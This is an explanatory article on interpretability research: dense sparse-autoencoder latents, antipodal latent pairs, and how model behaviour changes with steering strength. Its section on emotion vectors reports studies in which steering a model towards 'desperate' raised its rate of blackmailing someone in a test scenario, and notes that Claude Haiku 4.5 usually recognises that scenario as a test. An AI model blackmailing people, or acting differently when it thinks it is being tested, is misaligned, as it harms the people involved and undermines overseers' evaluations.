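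### Telling a subtype from a slice

Researchers who find several related latents have to work out whether these represent different things or different amounts of the same thing. One clue is whether the language model itself makes similar distinctions. Cammarata trained versions of an improved image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. No SAE was involved, so an SAE's sparsity penalty can't explain these distinctions.

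Activation coverage, a common test for latents, is the share of a narrow latent's firings on which a broader latent is also on. Cao and colleagues show how this on/off measure can fail. One latent fired mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". It had high coverage of three narrower latents, two of which represented more specific cases of time. The third fired on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", for which the time latent was also on, but only weakly.

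They also propose a test of direction. They train a linear probe to detect when the narrow latent fires and treat the probe's direction as the true direction of the concept. Then they measure how closely each latent's direction matches it and use the lower of the two scores as the pair's score. If the narrow latent scores 0.8 and the broad one 0.5, the pair scores 0.5. The political latent's pairing with the time latent scored much lower than the other two pairings.

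This test can reject unrelated latents, but it doesn't distinguish subtypes from slices. A latent for fury could fire only when the general anger latent did, and share much of its direction, whether fury is a distinct state or just the top of the range. Other evidence can help:

- Gaps between values. Activations from distinct subtypes should form clusters, while those from a continuous range should fill the space between them. The test texts need to include intermediate cases, since gaps in the texts would produce gaps in the activations.
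- Repeated training. If the boundaries between latents move when researchers change the SAE's size or random seed, they are probably slices. Stable boundaries are weaker evidence, because the same training method could keep cutting a range in the same places.
- Effects on the output. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for "the" in machine-learning text promotes words such as "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Different amounts of one quantity would be unlikely to have such different effects.

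A later layer can also turn a continuous range into distinct categories, as the attention head in the bracket circuit does with its steep threshold. A version of the interchange test could detect this. Suppose one latent covers anger ratings from 4 to 6 and another covers 6 to 8. Researchers could replace the activation for a rating of 5.5 with the one for 6.5, which crosses the boundary, and the activation for 6.5 with the one for 7.5, which doesn't. If crossing the boundary consistently changes the output much more, the model probably processes the two ranges differently. If the changes are about the same size, the boundary more likely comes from the SAE.

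## Features that are active most of the time

Dense latents are on for 10% to 50% of tokens, often in passages with no obvious topic in common, so knowing that one is on rules out very little. Much of their information is in their magnitude, which an on/off reading discards.

Some latents are on even more often. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that, across many SAEs, typically 0.02–0.04% of latents fired on more than 90% of inputs, which would be about three to seven latents in an SAE with 16,384. The share was highest, at 10.18%, in a JumpReLU SAE for a Pythia model. The most frequently active latent typically fired on at least 99% of inputs in ReLU, Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, but on only about 60% in TopK SAEs.

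### Why dense latents looked like a mistake

SAEs are supposed to find sparse features, so a latent that is on half the time looks like a failure of training. Anthropic's researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had often assumed such activations were uninterpretable noise. In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that dense latents also tend to get worse interpretability scores than rare ones.

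Training allows dense latents because an L0 penalty depends, on average, only on the sum of all the latents' firing frequencies. One latent that is on for 50% of tokens therefore adds the same penalty as 500 latents that are each on for 0.1%. If the dense latent reduces the reconstruction error more than the 500 rare ones would, training favours it. TopK also allows dense latents, because it limits how many latents are on for each token but not how often any one of them is on.

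This explains how an SAE could get away with dense latents, but not whether the language model has anything dense for them to represent.

### Training again without the dense directions

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, by Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), tested this on layer 25, the last layer of Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B. The researchers trained a TopK SAE on a billion tokens of web text. They then removed the part of each activation vector that lay in the subspace spanned by the SAE's dense latents, and trained a new SAE on what remained. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of non-dense latents.

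With both 16,384 and 32,768 latents, the SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control learned far more. This suggests that dense latents depend on the data, because an SAE that produced them regardless should have found other directions to use. Longer training didn't remove dense latents, whose number levelled off within about the first 100,000 steps.

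The control removes the same number of sparse latents, but removing the dense latents probably took away much more of the activations' variance, because some of them reconstruct directions along which the activations vary a lot. A control matched on variance would show whether dense latents depend on these particular directions or just on having some high-variance directions available. Either way, the experiment concerns what the activations contain, so it doesn't show that the language model uses the dense subspace or the magnitudes within it.

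The individual dense latents are less reliable than the subspace they span. An earlier workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learned the same dense subspace but different latents within it. For example, a model might use one direction for position in a sentence and another for position in a paragraph, with both varying on nearly every token. Two latents that each mix the two positions could reconstruct the activations just as well, and training for sparsity would do little to separate them. A dense latent that looks uninterpretable may therefore be part of an interpretable subspace.

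### Two latents for one line

Most of the very dense latents come in antipodal pairs. Sun and colleagues gave each latent i an antipodality score:

s_i = max over j ≠ i of cos(e_i, e_j) × cos(d_i, d_j)

The score for a pair of latents is the cosine of the angle between their encoder directions multiplied by the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions. For example, cosines of −0.95 for the encoders and −0.98 for the decoders give a score of 0.93. Two nearly identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers didn't find any.

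The score rose strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The trend also appeared in GPT-2, in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and at another layer of Gemma.

A small example shows why an SAE would do this. Suppose a quantity takes the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often. A single latent measuring the distance above 1 would have activations of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 10, and would be on 80% of the time. If the SAE's bias instead supplies the median, 3, one latent can represent the amount above 3 and another the amount below it. Each is on 40% of the time, and their activations add up to 6, so the pair has a lower L1 penalty.

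*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* proves that two opposite latents are always enough for a single quantity like this, even if it has an unusual cluster of extreme values. If the quantity is at its minimum more than half the time, one latent is enough. On this account, the latents are paired because the SAE doesn't allow negative activations, and they are dense because of the data. The theory also predicts that no latent in such a code is on more than half the time. But *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found many SAEs with latents that are almost always on, so real SAEs must sometimes violate the theory's assumptions or fall short of its optimum.

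For an ideal pair, "on" means only that the quantity is on one side of its median. In the example, 4 and 5 give the same on/off record, although 5 is twice as far from the median.

Other sparse networks don't necessarily form pairs. Anthropic's researchers examined the ten densest latents of a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can contribute to the outputs of several layers. They had plausible interpretations for six, many of which concerned grammar or the way text splits into tokens. The two most complementary latents, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for tokens that might, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. Transcoder latents may differ in geometry from SAE latents because they represent parts of a computation rather than parts of an activation vector. The transcoder had these dense latents even though its 30 million latents left plenty of room to split them up.

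### What the dense latents track

Sun and colleagues then looked for possible roles for dense latents. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, and an automated test for each kind of latent.

| Kind of latent | Test | Does the test measure variation in size? |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation with distance from a boundary above 0.4, ignoring sign | Yes |
| Nullspace | More than 0.2 of the encoder's norm lies in the ten directions the output layer reads least | No |
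| Context-binding | More than 75% of changes under steering go the right way | No |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character | No |
| Meaningful-word | Part of speech predicts whether it fires, with a score above 0.75 | No |
| Principal component | Cosine above 0.75 with the direction in which activations vary most | No |

Only the position test measures how a latent's activation rises and falls. The other tests can identify a dense latent's role without showing that the size of its activation matters. Fewer than half of the dense latents fit any of the six kinds, and the rest remain unexplained.

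Position latents are most common in early layers and context-binding latents in the middle ones, while the last layers have more latents that act on the model's output. The dense subspace also changes with depth, with one fairly stable subspace in layers 0–4, another in layers 10–22 and a different one near the end.

### Position in a sentence, paragraph or text

A model can use a token's position at every step. For example, knowing how long the current sentence has run helps it predict a full stop. Sun and colleagues took 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens and projected the residual stream onto each dense latent's decoder direction. They then calculated the rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between this projection and the token's distance from the last full stop, the last newline or the start of the text. They counted a latent as tracking position if |ρ| was above 0.4.

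The researchers used the projection onto the latent's direction instead of the latent's activation because they suspected that the direction carries position information even below the JumpReLU threshold. If so, the latent would be off on many tokens where the model still represents how far along it is.

Some of the latents track something subtler than punctuation. Adding artificial newlines to a passage didn't disrupt a paragraph-tracking latent, which suggests that it follows real paragraph breaks. But the sentence and paragraph categories are hard to separate because full stops and newlines tend to occur together.

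A correlation above 0.4 doesn't establish that a latent carries a graded signal, because a pure switch can also pass this test. Suppose a latent is on for the first 10% of a range of positions and off for the rest. If all positions are equally common, its rank correlation with position is −√(3 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about −0.52. One of the sentence latents activates at the beginnings of sentences, as a switch might. Plotting the average projection against distance would show whether it changes gradually or drops suddenly.

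These results are also only correlations. The attention keys that grow with position in the weight-sparse models are better evidence, because they directly affect attention. A test for a direct effect in Gemma would replace the projection at the tenth token of a sentence with its value from the fifteenth, and check whether a full stop became more likely.

### A pair that changes how certain the model is

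The clearest evidence of graded computation comes from two nullspace latents. A model's output layer, the unembedding, converts the final residual stream vector into a score for each possible next token. Some directions in the residual stream, which together form a "quasi-nullspace", barely affect these scores but account for much of the vector's length.

In the layer 25 SAE, 99.6% of latents had little of their encoder direction in this space. Of the other 0.4%, 75% were dense, and these made up 40% of all the SAE's dense latents. Their activations were hard to interpret from text, and they mostly promoted strange tokens that had rarely appeared in training.

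A direction that the unembedding doesn't use can still affect the output through normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the vector by its root mean square size, so a larger component in that direction shrinks the components that the unembedding uses.

Suppose the part of the vector that the unembedding reads has length 4 and a nullspace part at right angles to it has length 3, so the whole vector has length 5. Removing the nullspace part reduces the length to 4, so normalisation leaves the remaining part 25% larger than before. If only two tokens were possible and their scores had differed by 2, they would now differ by 2.5. The more likely token's probability would rise from 88% to 92%, and the entropy of the prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, would fall from 0.53 to 0.39 bits.

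Sun and colleagues tested for this mechanism by ablating latents, replacing the value along each one's decoder direction with the constant value from the SAE's bias. They compared the latents most aligned with the nullspace, using one from each antipodal pair, with 50 random latents. Ablating some of the aligned latents changed the entropy much more than ablating the random ones did, and latent 14325 had by far the largest effect. Ablating its pair lowered the entropy. The effect shrank substantially when they froze the normalisation factor at its original value, so most of it seems to go through normalisation, as the mechanism predicts.

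The combined activation of latent 14325 and its opposite, latent 13748, also correlated strongly with the model's entropy on ordinary text. If these latents affect the prediction through normalisation, the size of the value along their shared line must matter, because the vector's length varies continuously with it. If the nullspace part of the vector in the example were 1 instead of 3, the vector's length would be 4.1, and removing that part would hardly affect the prediction.

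Still, the ablation removed all the variation at once, so it didn't directly measure the effect of different sizes. Inserting several values along the line and plotting the resulting entropy would measure this. The finding also doesn't extend to every nullspace latent. Ablating some of them barely changed entropy, and Sun and colleagues suggest that these might carry other internal signals, such as one involved in attention sinks.

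### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

Some dense latents in the middle layers stay on for long stretches of text. They seem to have a specific meaning within a document, but that meaning changes from one document to the next. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 fired on facts about a casino, while its opposite, latent 2009, fired on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, one of the two fired on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

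Sun and colleagues call these context-binding latents. They suggest that each pair may act as a register that tracks which of the current text's main ideas is active. The same register would track different ideas in a different text.

They tested this by steering:

1. They gave Gemma 2 2B a passage of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases on which each latent of a pair had fired.
2. They let the model continue the passage without steering. A second language model judged whether the continuation was more like the first latent's phrases, more like the second's, or unclear.
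3. They generated the continuation again, steering towards each latent in turn. To do this, they removed the line that the two latents share and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier activation in that passage.
4. They counted how often a changed judgement matched the direction of steering.

About half the changes would match if the direction made no difference. For several pairs the share was much higher, including 81.5% for one in layer 13 and 76.5% for another in layer 12. This is causal evidence that these directions influence what the model writes about.

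Across the eleven pairs for which the paper gives figures, the judge found 2–5% of continuations unclear when the example phrases came from the same document, but 53–80% unclear when they came from other documents. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a continuation about a casino will resemble other phrases from the casino document more than phrases about healthcare. The latents might also represent some abstract property that is hard to recognise across topics, and Sun and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out.

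The sign and size of such a latent have no fixed meaning across documents. A label based on the casino document would be wrong for the healthcare document, even if the activation was equally strong in both. Within one document, an on/off reading might work quite well, because the important thing seems to be which latent of the pair is on. These latents show that the model can use a dense direction, but not whether a stronger activation ties the text more closely to an idea, because the experiment steered by a fixed multiple.

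### Frequent activity without clear gradation

A feature can be dense because what it represents is common. Meaningful-word latents fire mainly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which make up a large share of any text. Sun and colleagues recorded only whether each latent fired on each of about 200,000 tokens, and tested how well a word's part of speech predicted firing. Many dense latents in early layers scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance. Because both the prediction and the outcome were yes-or-no, this score is the average of the shares of firings and non-firings that part of speech correctly predicted. The results are compatible with a true on/off feature that is often on.

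Alphabet latents act on the next token's first letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Layer 25 had 114 alphabet latents, of which 21 were dense, making up about a fifth of all dense latents in that layer. Narrower alphabet latents fire much less often. One for tokens beginning with "br" fires on only 0.6% of tokens. Whether an alphabet latent is dense therefore depends partly on how the SAE has split the alphabet. Doubling a latent's activation doubles what it adds to the scores of the tokens it affects before normalisation, so magnitude could matter. However, the researchers identified the latents from their weights and didn't test the effects of different activations.

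The principal component latents are the hardest to explain. One antipodal pair consistently reconstructs most of the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, but the pair's activations have no obvious meaning. Training favors learning this direction because reconstructing it poorly would add a lot of squared error. The pair is therefore evidence that the activations vary along this direction, but the language model may make little use of that variation.

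### Whether better training would remove them

If dense latents come from a loophole in the L0 penalty, researchers could close it. Smith and colleagues tried adding a term that grows with the square of a latent's firing frequency. A latent with frequency p then pays a penalty proportional to

p + p²/p₀

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term becomes as large as the first. With p₀ at 0.1, a latent on for 0.1% of tokens pays only 1% more than before, while one on for half of them pays six times as much.

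Researchers trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, using a penalty that largely eliminated high-frequency latents and made reconstruction only slightly worse at the same sparsity. Interpretability scores, weighted by how often each latent fires, also tended to be better than those of standard JumpReLU SAEs. This is the best evidence that SAEs don't need dense latents.

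But an SAE can lower the penalty by splitting a dense latent into several less frequent ones. Suppose a latent that is on for half of all tokens splits into five, each covering a different band of its range and on for 10% of tokens. The penalty falls from 3 to 1, but the total firing frequency is still 0.5, and together the five latents represent the same quantity on the same tokens. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility, saying the penalty may be "sweeping the problem under the rug". A reader of their post objected that dense latents could be the axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would take the SAE further from the model's real features. One of the team replied that something like this was quite plausible.

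Google DeepMind later trained the *Gemma Scope 2* SAEs for Gemma 3 with a penalty on high-frequency latents (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, this prevented such latents from forming. Finding no dense latents in these SAEs therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 has no dense features. Any dense information must be spread over rarer latents or left in the reconstruction error.

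Another possibility is that SAEs develop bad latents because researchers allow the wrong number to be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) tested this on artificial data with 50 known features, about 11 of which were present at a time. An SAE with an average of 11 active latents recovered the features exactly. With an average of only 5, every latent mixed several features together, and the latents for frequent features were affected most. Training for low reconstruction error favors this mixing, because the SAE with mixed latents had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for one with the correct directions and the same number of active latents.

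Some uninterpretable dense latents may be mixtures of features that a better sparsity level would separate. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the best number of active latents is about 200–250, but most public SAEs use fewer than 100. Allowing too many active latents also causes mixing, and a limit of 750 seemed too high for some latents and too low for others. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy combinations of sparse features, but they found that changing the sparsity level and the SAE's size did not remove the principal component latents.

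The artificial data also show that a correctly trained SAE can have dense latents. The researchers set the features' firing probabilities to fall evenly from 34.5% to 5%, so 41 of the 50 features had probabilities above 10%. Most latents in the SAE that recovered these features perfectly would therefore count as dense. Whether a good SAE for a language model has dense latents depends on how often the model's own features fire.

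Some improvements might make dense latents easier to find. Matryoshka SAEs train a small set of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own before adding the rest, which encourages some latents to stay general. *a bunch of matryoshka saes* argues that Matryoshka SAEs should be much better at finding common concepts such as parts of speech, which feature absorption breaks up in standard SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 combines a version of this method with the frequency penalty, so its training encourages general latents but also penalizes any that fire too often.

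The retraining experiment and the entropy result make it unlikely that dense latents are all artefacts, though many individual ones could be. Training a frequency-penalised SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B would test this more directly. If its latents could still reconstruct the value along the entropy line, the penalty would only have split a dense feature into latents that are active less often. If they couldn't, inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model should disturb the model's entropy, and the SAE would have lost something the model uses.

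## How behaviour changes as a feature is strengthened or weakened

The usual way to change a feature's magnitude is steering, which replaces the activation vector h as follows:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the feature's direction and α is the steering strength, which is positive to strengthen the feature and negative to weaken it. Researchers often compute v as a difference between average activations, as they do for persona vectors, or use the decoder direction of an SAE latent.

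The value of α means little by itself, because the size of the change also depends on the length of v and on how many layers and tokens it is applied to. Some studies leave v at its original length, while others measure strength as a fraction of the activation vector's typical length. A strength of 1 can therefore be a typical setting in one study and produce nonsense in another.

### Why a gradual push can look like a switch

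Suppose steering makes a model more likely to refuse a request. The log-odds of refusal are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of refusal. If the log-odds are −4 without steering and each unit of steering strength adds 1, the log-odds at strength α are −4 + α.

| Strength α | Log-odds | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% |
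| 6 | 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 4 | 98% |

Each step in the table multiplies the odds of refusal by about 7.4. But the first step adds 10 percentage points to the probability and the second adds 38. Someone who tested only strengths of 0 and 8 would see the model go from almost never refusing to almost always refusing.

The change looks even more abrupt under greedy decoding, where the model always picks its most likely answer, because it never refuses at α = 3.9 and always refuses at α = 4.1. A sudden change in the output is therefore weak evidence that the feature is on or off. Seeing no change is also weak evidence that strengthening the feature had no effect. Raising α from 0 to 1 more than doubles the probability of refusal, from 1.8% to 4.7%, but 20 sampled answers at each strength could easily contain no refusals.

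Plotting the log-odds of the behaviour at many feature strengths would help show how the model uses the feature. The log-odds would rise steadily if the model used the feature's magnitude in a graded way, and would jump once and then stay flat if it used the feature as a switch.

### What theory predicts about stronger steering

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of the steering strength α in a simplified language model. The model has a vector for each context and a single linear layer that turns that vector into scores for the next token. It has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Under these assumptions, steering multiplies the probability of each token z by e^(αM(z)), then rescales the probabilities so that they add to 1. M(z) measures how much more likely the token is in texts that show the target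 property than in texts that don't.

Suppose we steer towards joy, and M is 0 for neutral words, 1 for "happy" and 2 for "ecstatic".

| Strength α | Neutral words | "Happy" | "Ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 74% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 43% | 32% | 26% |
| 3 | 13% | 27% | 60% |
| 4 | 3% | 14% | 84% |

As steering gets stronger, "happy" becomes more likely and then less likely, because "ecstatic" gains faster. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens rise and then fall like this, except those with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest, which keep falling. Tokens that belong to the target concept peak later than other tokens. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 10% to 97% in this example. A researcher who tracked only "happy" could wrongly conclude that strong steering reduces joy.

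Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text. For small α, the theorem gives the increase in loss as approximately

½Vα²

where V is the average variance of M over the model's predictions. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. There is no term proportional to α because the unsteered model already has the lowest possible loss, so its loss curve is flat at that point.

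The quadratic rule holds only when α is near zero. As α grows in a real transformer, αv eventually becomes so much larger than h that h hardly matters. Normalisation then removes the vector's extra length, so the output depends on the direction of v but not on the prompt, and the loss stops rising.

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven language models and found the U-shaped loss near zero and the plateau at large strengths. To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at each strength, and a second model judged whether the concept was present. The curves were mostly S-shaped. Some departed from this pattern because punctuation became the most likely next token, which produced degenerate text.

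With 384 completions per strength, sampling error is fairly small, at most about 2.6 percentage points if the completions are independent. But twelve prompts are too few to show how much the response varies between prompts. The judge gave only yes-or-no answers, so a mildly joyful text counted the same as an ecstatic one. The curves therefore show how often a concept appears as strength changes, but not how intense it is.

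### Flip points and collapse points

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models ranging from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Jeong looked for three points on each response curve: a flip point where the behaviour changes, a "sweet spot" where steering works best, and a collapse point where the text breaks down.

The clearest flip was in GPT-2, which Jeong steered from aggression towards calm. When the steering strength rose from 0.01 to 0.02, a separate emotion classifier's score for anger in the output fell from 0.945 to 0.041, and its score for joy rose from 0.001 to 0.527. However, Jeong tested no strengths in between and used greedy decoding, which can turn a gradual change in probabilities into a sudden change in the text. Once one early word changes, the rest of the text may change too.

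The strengths are also larger than they look, because Jeong added the vector at all twelve of GPT-2's layers. A strength of 0.02 adds up to roughly a quarter of the activation's length if later layers neither amplify nor cancel the additions.

The models' text collapsed in different ways as the strength increased. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.05 increased the perplexity of the text from 29.8 to 52.1 for GPT-2 and from 14.9 to 1,869.8 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B. Perplexity alone would not have revealed the collapse of Gemma-3 1B's text. The text became clearly worse, but its perplexity fell because the model repeated phrases such as "contentment contentment", and repetition is easy to predict.

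A larger study found that strong steering can also weaken the trait it is meant to strengthen. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, coherence and relevance. Trait scores typically peaked at low or moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. A minority of behaviours, mostly involving style or formatting, benefited from stronger steering.

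This decline doesn't necessarily contradict the S-shaped curve that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived. Their theory concerns the probability of the next token, whereas Bas and Novak scored whole answers. A model may keep producing words related to a trait but no longer write answers in which a judge recognises that trait.

The range of strengths at which steering works can be narrow. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, steered two reasoning models with vectors for mathematical concepts such as "group" and "ring". In the larger model, the vectors worked only at strengths between 0.15 and 0.55 times the activation's typical length. Below that range they had little effect, and above it the model's text became incoherent.

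Even within the range, steering changed the concept's measured magnitude more than it changed the text. Gangloff passed the steered text back through the unsteered model and measured the text's projection on the concept's vector. Steering at 0.55 raised the projection by 0.21 standard deviations, but a judge saw no more of the concept in the text. Inserting a single sentence about the concept raised the projection by only 0.15, and the judge did see more of the concept. A higher projection doesn't guarantee that the text is more about the concept.

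### Steering with emotion vectors

Emotion vectors seem to have much stronger effects than the mathematical vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues, who found that emotion readings in Claude follow the danger described in a message, also used these vectors for steering. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail someone, steering towards "desperate" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%. Jeong notes that steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. Gangloff puts the strength of the "desperate" steering at 0.05, which had no measurable effect with the mathematical vectors, but warns that the models, layers and outcomes differ.

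The size of the first effect, 50 percentage points, depends on the scenario as well as the vector. Going from 22% to 72% multiplies the odds of blackmail by about 9. The same multiplication would raise a 2% rate to 16% and a 0.1% rate to only 0.9%. The vector therefore looks more powerful in a scenario where the model is already fairly likely to blackmail. Two rates also aren't enough to tell whether behaviour changed gradually or suddenly between them.

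Steering features that look alike can have very different effects. In its May 2026 updates, Anthropic described several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. This model usually recognises the blackmail scenario as a test and refuses to take part. Strengthening one of the features made it blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. The feature that led to blackmail connected to later features about acting on desperation, while the others connected to features about discussing it.

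The same feature can also have no effect on one prompt and a large effect on another, so a single dose-response curve can't describe it. Anthropic compared two features that both activate on the word "green". Weakening one changed the model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red. Weakening the other didn't change that answer, but it did change the answer to a question about green's hex code, the number that represents the colour on web pages.

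### From "some" to "not all"

Steering could also show whether a model represents an inference as a matter of degree. People who hear "some pets sleep in the sun" usually infer that not all pets do. They are less likely to infer "not hot" from "warm". Cho (2026), in *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity*, examined 121 word pairs like some/all and warm/hot in four language models.

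For each pair, Cho compared the model's representations of three sentences, for example one with "some", one with "all" and one with "not all". The steering direction ran from the "all" type of sentence to the "not all" type. Cho added this direction to the representation of the "some" sentence and checked which of the other two representations the result resembled more.

Steering every pair by the same amount made the "not all" reading more common but erased most of the differences between pairs. Correlations with the unsteered preferences were between −0.02 and 0.05. Cho then divided the pairs into five grades and steered the higher grades more strongly. This raised the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.39, which Cho takes as evidence that the models encode graded sensitivity to these inferences.

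Much of this gradation follows from the experiment's design. Cho pushed pairs such as "some" and "all" harder because they belonged to a higher grade, so they would be expected to move further. Adding a large enough step towards "not all" would also make almost any vector more similar to it. Cho changed the representations after extracting them from the model, so the model never used the altered values to produce an answer. The study shows that varying α can reproduce graded differences between word pairs, but not that the models use such differences.

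### Inputs that move the wrong way

The average response can rise smoothly as steering gets stronger, even though the response falls on some inputs. For example, if steering raises the log-odds of a behaviour by 3 on two-thirds of inputs and lowers them by 1 on the rest, the average still rises by about 1.7.

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviours such as preferring an immediate reward. Braun measured the difference between the two answers' scores, which avoids the distortion from converting log-odds to probabilities. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of inputs, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets of questions.

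When steering along v shifts behaviour the wrong way on an input, v may be a poor direction for that input, in which case the response is weak evidence about how the model uses the feature's magnitude. Braun compared the activations for the two answers to each question and found that the differences pointed in less consistent directions for behaviours that were hard to steer. The lengths of these differences varied about as much, relative to their average, for easy behaviours as for hard ones, so a need for different strengths on different inputs doesn't seem to explain why some behaviours are harder to steer.

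Steering was also more reliable when the activations for the two answers were well separated along v. Braun measured this separation as the distance between the two averages divided by the activations' typical spread. If the averages are 10 apart, a spread of 2 gives a separation of 5, and a spread of 20 gives 0.5.

Bas and Novak reached the opposite conclusion from Braun. Across their 50 behaviours, the correlation between separation and trait score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero. But the two studies may have measured different things. Bas and Novak didn't divide by the spread, and they describe their measure as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in trait scores in another. They also judged open-ended answers, where incoherent text can lower the score, while Braun compared two answer tokens. Braun's result seems more informative about separation itself,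 but it may not apply to longer texts.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, offer a geometric reason why the effects of steering are hard to predict. For any input, steering in some ideal direction produces a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. A general steering vector usually points slightly to one side of that direction. The sideways part can strengthen the target concept or competing ones, depending on what else the input's activation represents. In their theory, researchers can estimate the size of the sideways part, but not which effect it will have on a particular input.

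### Strengths outside the natural range

Steering often sets features to values that ordinary text never produces. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation. When asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, the model then answered "Walk across the bridge" instead of "Walk", as Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) recount in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*. The change shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not that the model distinguishes between half the maximum and the maximum. Ronge and colleagues reproduced basic feature steering in Llama 3.1, but found that it was fragile and that the results depended on the steering strength, the layer and the context.

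Suppose the bridge latent ranges from 0 to 6 on ordinary text. Adding 30 puts the model in a state it has probably never been in. Adding 3 is less extreme, but a token already at 6 would still reach 9, above the latent's usual range. Steering every token at once is also unnatural for a latent that usually fires on only a few. The experiment with context-binding latents partly avoided these problems by scaling each change to the latent's earlier activation in the same passage.

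A more informative experiment would keep the latent within its natural range, as the interchange test does. A researcher could take tokens on which the bridge latent is at 6, set it to 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in turn, and measure the log-odds of some output at each value. If the latent works as a switch, the log-odds should stay about the same until the value falls below some threshold. If its magnitude matters, they should also change between 6 and 3. The experiment would need many prompts, because the latent might affect the output on only some of them.

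*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) comes close to this design. Adding "not" to a prompt changes which answer a model should prefer and also changes the activations of many neurons. The study selected 256 neurons involved in this change. In one intervention it restored them to their values without the negation, and in another it doubled the difference the negation had made. It measured how each intervention changed each answer's log-probability, relative to the ordinary negated prompt.

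| Size of the neurons' response to "not" | Original answer | Alternative answer | Alternative minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | +4.05 | −2.47 | −6.52 |
| Natural | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Doubled | −8.26 | −1.06 | +7.20 |

Doubling the neurons' response moved the gap between the answers about as far as removing the response did, in the opposite direction. Restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Doubling would have made little difference if the neurons had worked together as a simple switch, so this is fairly good evidence that the size of the response matters. However, doubling may have taken some neurons outside their natural range. The result is also for 256 neurons together, so it can't show how the model responds to any one of them.

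The alternative answer's probability was highest when the neurons responded at their natural strength. Doubling their response lowered the probability of both answers, but the original's fell much further, so the alternative gained only relative to the original. A study that measured only the gap between the two answers would have missed that the alternative had also become less likely.

### Activation plateaus

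Some experiments suggest that small changes to a model's activations have little effect on its output. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) took the activations for two prompts after the first layer and moved gradually from one to the other. The output hardly changed for much of the way, then changed sharply. The paper describes the residual stream as divided into stable regions, which appear to correspond to differences in meaning. The boundaries between regions became sharper as training progressed and were sharper in larger models.

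Within a stable region, different activations produce nearly the same output, which must be true if features can be treated as on or off. A typical path from one prompt to another crossed only one boundary between regions, although hundreds or thousands of the model's internal gates changed sign along the way. But moving between prompts changes many features at once, so the sharp change in output at the boundary doesn't show that any single feature acted as a switch.

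*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) rotates an activation vector towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and records the smallest angle at which later activations change by more than a set amount. Suppose the vector has length 10 and is at right angles to the chosen direction. A rotation of 10° then adds 1.7 along the chosen direction and reduces the component along the original direction from 10 to 9.8. Small rotations of real activations had little effect on later activations, and models were more sensitive to some directions than to others.

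These flat stretches, called activation plateaus, could explain why weak steering sometimes does nothing. Later layers may correct a small change but not a large one. This effect can't appear in the simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed, because that model has no later layers.

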